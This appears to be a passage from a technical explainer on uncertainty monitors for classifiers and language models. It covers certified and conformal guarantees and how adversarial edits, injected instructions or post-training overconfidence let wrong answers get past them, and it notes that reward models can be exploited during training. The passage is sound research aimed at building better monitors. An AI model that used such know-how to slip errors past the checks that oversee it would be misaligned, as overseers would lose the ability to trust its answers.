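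A monitor receives only the possibly altered image, so it has to apply the bound in reverse. To guarantee that the original image had a confidence above 0.95, when the image may have been changed by up to 0.25, it must require a confidence of 0.996. It therefore rejects many unaltered images with confidence between 0.95 and 0.996. The noise also reduces accuracy, and estimating the averages takes many passes through the network for each input.

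The certificate limits how much an attacker can raise confidence, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. If the model gives a wrong answer for a real photograph with a smoothed confidence of 0.999, the attacker can submit the photograph unaltered and the monitor will accept the answer.

### Conformal sets under attack

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee by returning a set of labels instead of one. Using labelled data held back from training, the engineer finds a value $t$ such that the model assigns the true label a probability of at least $t$ on, say, 99% of examples. For a new input, the set contains every label that meets this threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-back data, the set contains the true label with a probability of about 99% or more. A monitor can accept the answer when the set has exactly one label and send the input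 to a person otherwise.

An attack breaks this guarantee because altered inputs don't come from the same source as the calibration data. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* notes that this weakness has led researchers to develop robust variants. One way to build such a variant is to use smoothed probabilities and lower the threshold to allow for the worst possible change of size $r$:

$$t_r=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(t)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

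If the true label had a smoothed probability of at least $t$ before the attack, it still has at least $t_r$ afterwards, so it stays in the set. The 99% guarantee therefore holds for any attack within the limit.

Lowering the threshold makes the sets larger. With $t=0.20$ and $r=\sigma$, the new threshold is 0.033. An image with smoothed probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would get a set with one label at the original threshold, but now gets all three and goes to a person. The monitor can accept an answer only if every other label has a smoothed probability below 0.033.

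In exchange, the method limits the quantity that matters for security, $R_{\text{adv}}$, which is the share of inputs on which an attacker can get an error past the monitor. This share is at most about 1%, because a wrong answer can get through only if the true label is missing from the set. The error rate among accepted answers can be higher, up to 5% if the monitor accepts only 20% of inputs. The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs are a random sample from the source. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph may pick one from the unprotected 1%.

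### Why the certified region is too small

Both guarantees cover a ball around the original input, and moves along the manifold often end far outside that ball. For example, an image might show a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, a change of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, in Euclidean norm. The stroke looks almost the same, but the change is 18 times as large as the 0.35 in the certificate above.

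A larger $\sigma$ would extend the certificate, but it would have to be about 4.5 to cover this move in the same example. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would make the image unrecognisable. The ball is also too wide in other directions, where it includes a vast number of images that no camera would produce. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, which is part of why it requires so much caution.

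One alternative is to define the allowed changes with a model of realistic variation. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trains classifiers with learned models of natural variation and, in a separate chapter, works on certifying networks against real-world data shifts. A defence could also apply smoothing in latent space by adding noise to an image's latent code and averaging the classifier's probabilities over the decoded images. The same inequality would then limit how much confidence can change within a given latent distance, even if the pixels change a lot.

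Such a certificate covers only images that the decoder can produce, so an attacker who submits pixels rather than latent codes can use realistic images outside that set. It also limits changes in confidence but does not guarantee that the true label stays the same, so a path from a 7 to a 9 could remain within the certified distance.

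## Language models and their confidence estimates

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a softmax probability, as an image classifier does with labels, so confidence, entropy and calibration apply to language models too. The attacks apply less directly because text is discrete. An attacker has to replace, add or remove whole words or characters, and can't make a change as small as shifting a pixel value by 1/255.

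### Stand-ins for the data manifold

Researchers can't explicitly define the manifold of real questions, so they usually require an altered text to be fluent, to keep its meaning, or to have a high probability under a language model, though each of these conditions can fail.

Fluency is a poor test of whether a question is on the data manifold. It excludes misspelt questions, which real users often send, but allows a well-written question about a person who never existed.

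Researchers often compute a similarity score to check that an altered text keeps its original meaning, but the score can miss the detail that matters. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten cheque, where misreading one digit makes the answer wrong but hardly changes its overall meaning. Changing a year in a question could likewise change the correct answer while the similarity stays high. Small pixel changes that turn a 3 into a 5 pose the same problem. It is better to require, as *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) does, that the altered question have the same correct answers as the original.

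The usual measure of a text's probability is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A few strange words in a long text barely change this average. If 200 tokens average 3 nats each, perplexity is about 20, and making five of them very improbable, at 10 nats each, raises it only to about 24. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested a perplexity filter against phrases designed to lower a model's confidence. In most cases, the filter missed the majority of successful attacks.

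### Three confidence signals

The first signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$, a common summary is the geometric mean:

$$\bar p=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

This average can be high even when the model is unsure of the one token that decides whether the answer is right. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a crucial digit has 0.50, $\bar p$ is 0.957, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the answer. The monitor can also reject a correct answer, because a low probability may only mean that there are many ways to phrase it.

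The second signal is stated confidence, a number such as 90% that the model writes next to its answer when prompted. This method works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and need not match the token probabilities.

The third signal, semantic entropy, avoids the problem of phrasing. The monitor samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If group $k$ contains a share $q_k$ of the answers, then

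$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

Ten answers that split into groups of 5, 3 and 2 have a semantic entropy of $0.35+0.36+0.32=1.03$ nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers form one group with $q_1=1$, so their semantic entropy is zero, even if all ten are wrong.

High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate an error. Pawar and colleagues cite a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers.

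*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers. The table gives the AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones, averaged over eight question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy used five samples per question.

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
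| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

None of the three signals is strong, and the one that needs the least compute did best. Other ways of comparing sampled answers often did better than stated confidence, so the poor results for semantic entropy don't mean that sampling is useless.

A monitor also needs a threshold that still works when the questions change. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds for Llama-3-8B on maths problems, then used them on trivia questions. On average, the share of errors caught differed from the target by 7 percentage points for semantic entropy, 10 for token probabilities and 28 for stated confidence.

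### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu tested attacks that edit a question to make a model state a lower confidence. They attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 200 questions from each of three datasets: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They asked for confidence in four ways, such as directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table averages the results of two of the attacks over all 24 combinations of model, dataset and way of asking.

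| Edits to the question | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the most influential words | 29% | 18.5 points | 22% | 35% |
| Random synonyms, swaps and deletions | 43% | 17.6 points | 42% | 74% |

Across all questions, confidence fell by an average of 5.8 points under the first attack and 7.6 under the second. In a smaller test, the second attack lowered the confidence of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o by just under 5 points.

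Lower confidence makes a monitor reject more answers, which wastes people's time but doesn't let errors through. The changed answers are more dangerous because stated confidence often stayed high. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on the yes-or-no questions, random edits to the questions changed 29.5% of its correct answers but lowered its average confidence only from 95.1% to 91.6%. Some of the new answers may have been right for the edited question, since deleting a word can change its meaning.

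Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise stated confidence. They note that such attacks are possible but have little room to raise it, because the models are already so confident. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was above 90% on every dataset for three of the four ways of asking for it.

Stated confidence also responds weakly to damaged inputs. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original value. Adversarial sentences designed to reduce accuracy on another task lowered confidence by at most 5%. Newer reasoning models can have a similar problem. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), confidence scores clustered around 93–95% whether or not the answer was right, and their correlation with correctness was only 0.07.

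### Natural and unnatural changes

If the manifold constraint protected language models, natural-sounding changes should do less harm than unnatural ones. The evidence is mixed.

Obadinma and Zhu searched for phrases that lower a model's stated confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. One search allowed any sequence of words from a list, and another allowed only natural phrases. On Llama-3-8B, the unrestricted phrases lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points and the natural ones by 3.4. On GPT-3.5, the natural phrases had the larger effect, lowering confidence by 6.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the unrestricted ones. Random words lowered confidence by less than 1 point on both models. The natural phrases changed only about 7% of correct answers on either model, so they affected confidence much more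 than the answers.

Bakman and colleagues tried to make models overconfident by adding a short, fluent instruction to sound certain. The correct answers stayed the same, but many of the 19 uncertainty measures became worse at identifying errors. Measures based on token probabilities worsened most on GPT-4o-mini, while those that compare sampled answers worsened less. One or two random typos made little difference to most measures. The natural-sounding instruction was therefore more harmful than the unnatural typos, but the comparison is uneven because the typos were random and the instruction was designed to mislead.

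An attack that only tries to change the answer may be easier to detect. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) inserted instructions to answer wrongly into models' prompts. The most explicit instruction produced the highest uncertainty, and a softer version produced less. This resembles image attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, when the model is still unsure.

Paraphrasing a prompt before the model sees it is the closest text equivalent of purifying an image. Obadinma and Zhu found that paraphrasing did little to stop their attacks that used natural phrases, and that it changed the model's stated confidence on many prompts that contained no attack.

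### False answers that never vary

An attacker may not need to alter the text. An ordinary trivia question is a real input, like the unmodified photographs that DASH retrieved, and a language model may give the same false answer to it every time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected false answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 from models trained to follow instructions. When they sampled ten more answers to each question, the model kept repeating the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.78 for the same kinds of model before instruction training. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted false answers at any level of confidence and found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical responses for about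 12% of them.

Pawar and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, on seven datasets, usually sampling ten answers per question. Among questions that led to false answers, the share whose sampled answers all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions.

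The 99% figure probably overstates how often the samples were the same. The program grouped answers together if their similarity score was high enough, and two summaries with different wrong numbers can easily score that high. For GPT-5.4, a version of semantic entropy that uses the similarity scores instead of forming groups raised the AUC on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. This suggests that the samples did differ and that the grouping step discarded the differences. The same version didn't help with GPT-4.1-mini on that dataset.

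### What other signals recover

Token probabilities can vary across sampled answers even when the meaning doesn't. Pawar and colleagues tested a score called TopK, which adds the average token entropy to the variance in mean log-probability across sampled answers. GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's probability, so its score used only the variance. Even so, replacing semantic entropy with this score raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.72 on finance and law questions, and from 0.48 to 0.75 on reading comprehension.

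A classifier trained on both kinds of signal was the most consistent method. It was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best AUC in 20. But it needs labelled examples from the task. The datasets also had only 30 to 200 questions each, so close rankings are unreliable. Both signals also miss many errors. Among the false answers that formed a single group, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, had lower TopK uncertainty than the median correct answer.

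Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, measured confidence from the logits instead. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities contain no information about the logits' overall size. Ma and colleagues reasoned that larger logits indicate more relevant training, so they used the average logit. On questions where all the samples agreed, this gave an AUC between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than the 0.50 for semantic entropy but still too weak for a strict monitor.

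A second model helps more. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors where all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, which is almost inevitable because they were selected for not varying in meaning. A more informative result is that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

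Tan and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal values. On consistent errors, its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.86 using only the internal values of the model that wrote the answer, and between 0.79 and 0.93 when they added those of a second model reading the same answer. The second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. That is good protection against accidental errors, but an attacker who can query both models could search for questions on which they make the same mistake.

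None of these tests of combined signals included an attacker who tried to lower all the signals at once.

### Training as an unintended adversary

After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through post-training, in which developers train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Huang and colleagues tested five models before and after post-training on 22,267 trivia questions. After post-training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many false answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The table gives the coverage and selective risk, calculated from their counts, of a monitor that accepts every answer meeting that threshold.

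| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 25% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 31% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 25% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 24% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 40% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The trained models make more confident errors partly because they are confident more often (higher coverage), including when they are right. But selective risk also rose, by a factor of 3 to 10. A comparison at equal coverage would show more clearly how much the ranking of answers worsened. The prompt format also explains some of the change, but three of the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the original models when given the same plain prompts.

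Huang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to preference training, which widens the gap between the logits of preferred and rejected answers. The standard objective rewards widening this gap no matter how wide it already is. In tests on Mistral-7B, limiting the gap reduced confident errors by up to 35%.

Training with a reward can have a similar effect. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, give the ideal result of such training as

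$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for output $y$, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, and the wrong answer earns a reward 0.5 higher because it sounds better. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises its probability to 0.996. The chance that ten samples all give the wrong answer, and so have zero semantic entropy, rises from 0.6% to about 96%. Biéchy and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes a model's answers less varied and the model overconfident.

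The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Training tends to find outputs that the reward model mistakenly overrates. Developers can use an ensemble of reward models and use only the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the members disagree. The ensemble then works like an uncertainty monitor, and the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ works like a soft manifold constraint.

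Neither safeguard removes a rare but possible output that every member overrates. Suppose an output starts with a probability of one in a million, and every member scores it 5 points above all other outputs. The lowest score is then as high as the average, and there is no disagreement to penalise. After training, the output's probability is 2% with $\beta=0.5$ but 99.8% with $\beta=0.25$. An output that started at one in a trillion would reach just 0.05% with $\beta=0.25$. Staying close to the starting distribution can therefore keep out nearly impossible outputs, such as gibberish, but still allow unusual, plausible ones.

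In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in later training. Tan and colleagues' results on false answers also favour variety. Of the four second models they compared, the one that helped most was larger than the original and came from a different family.
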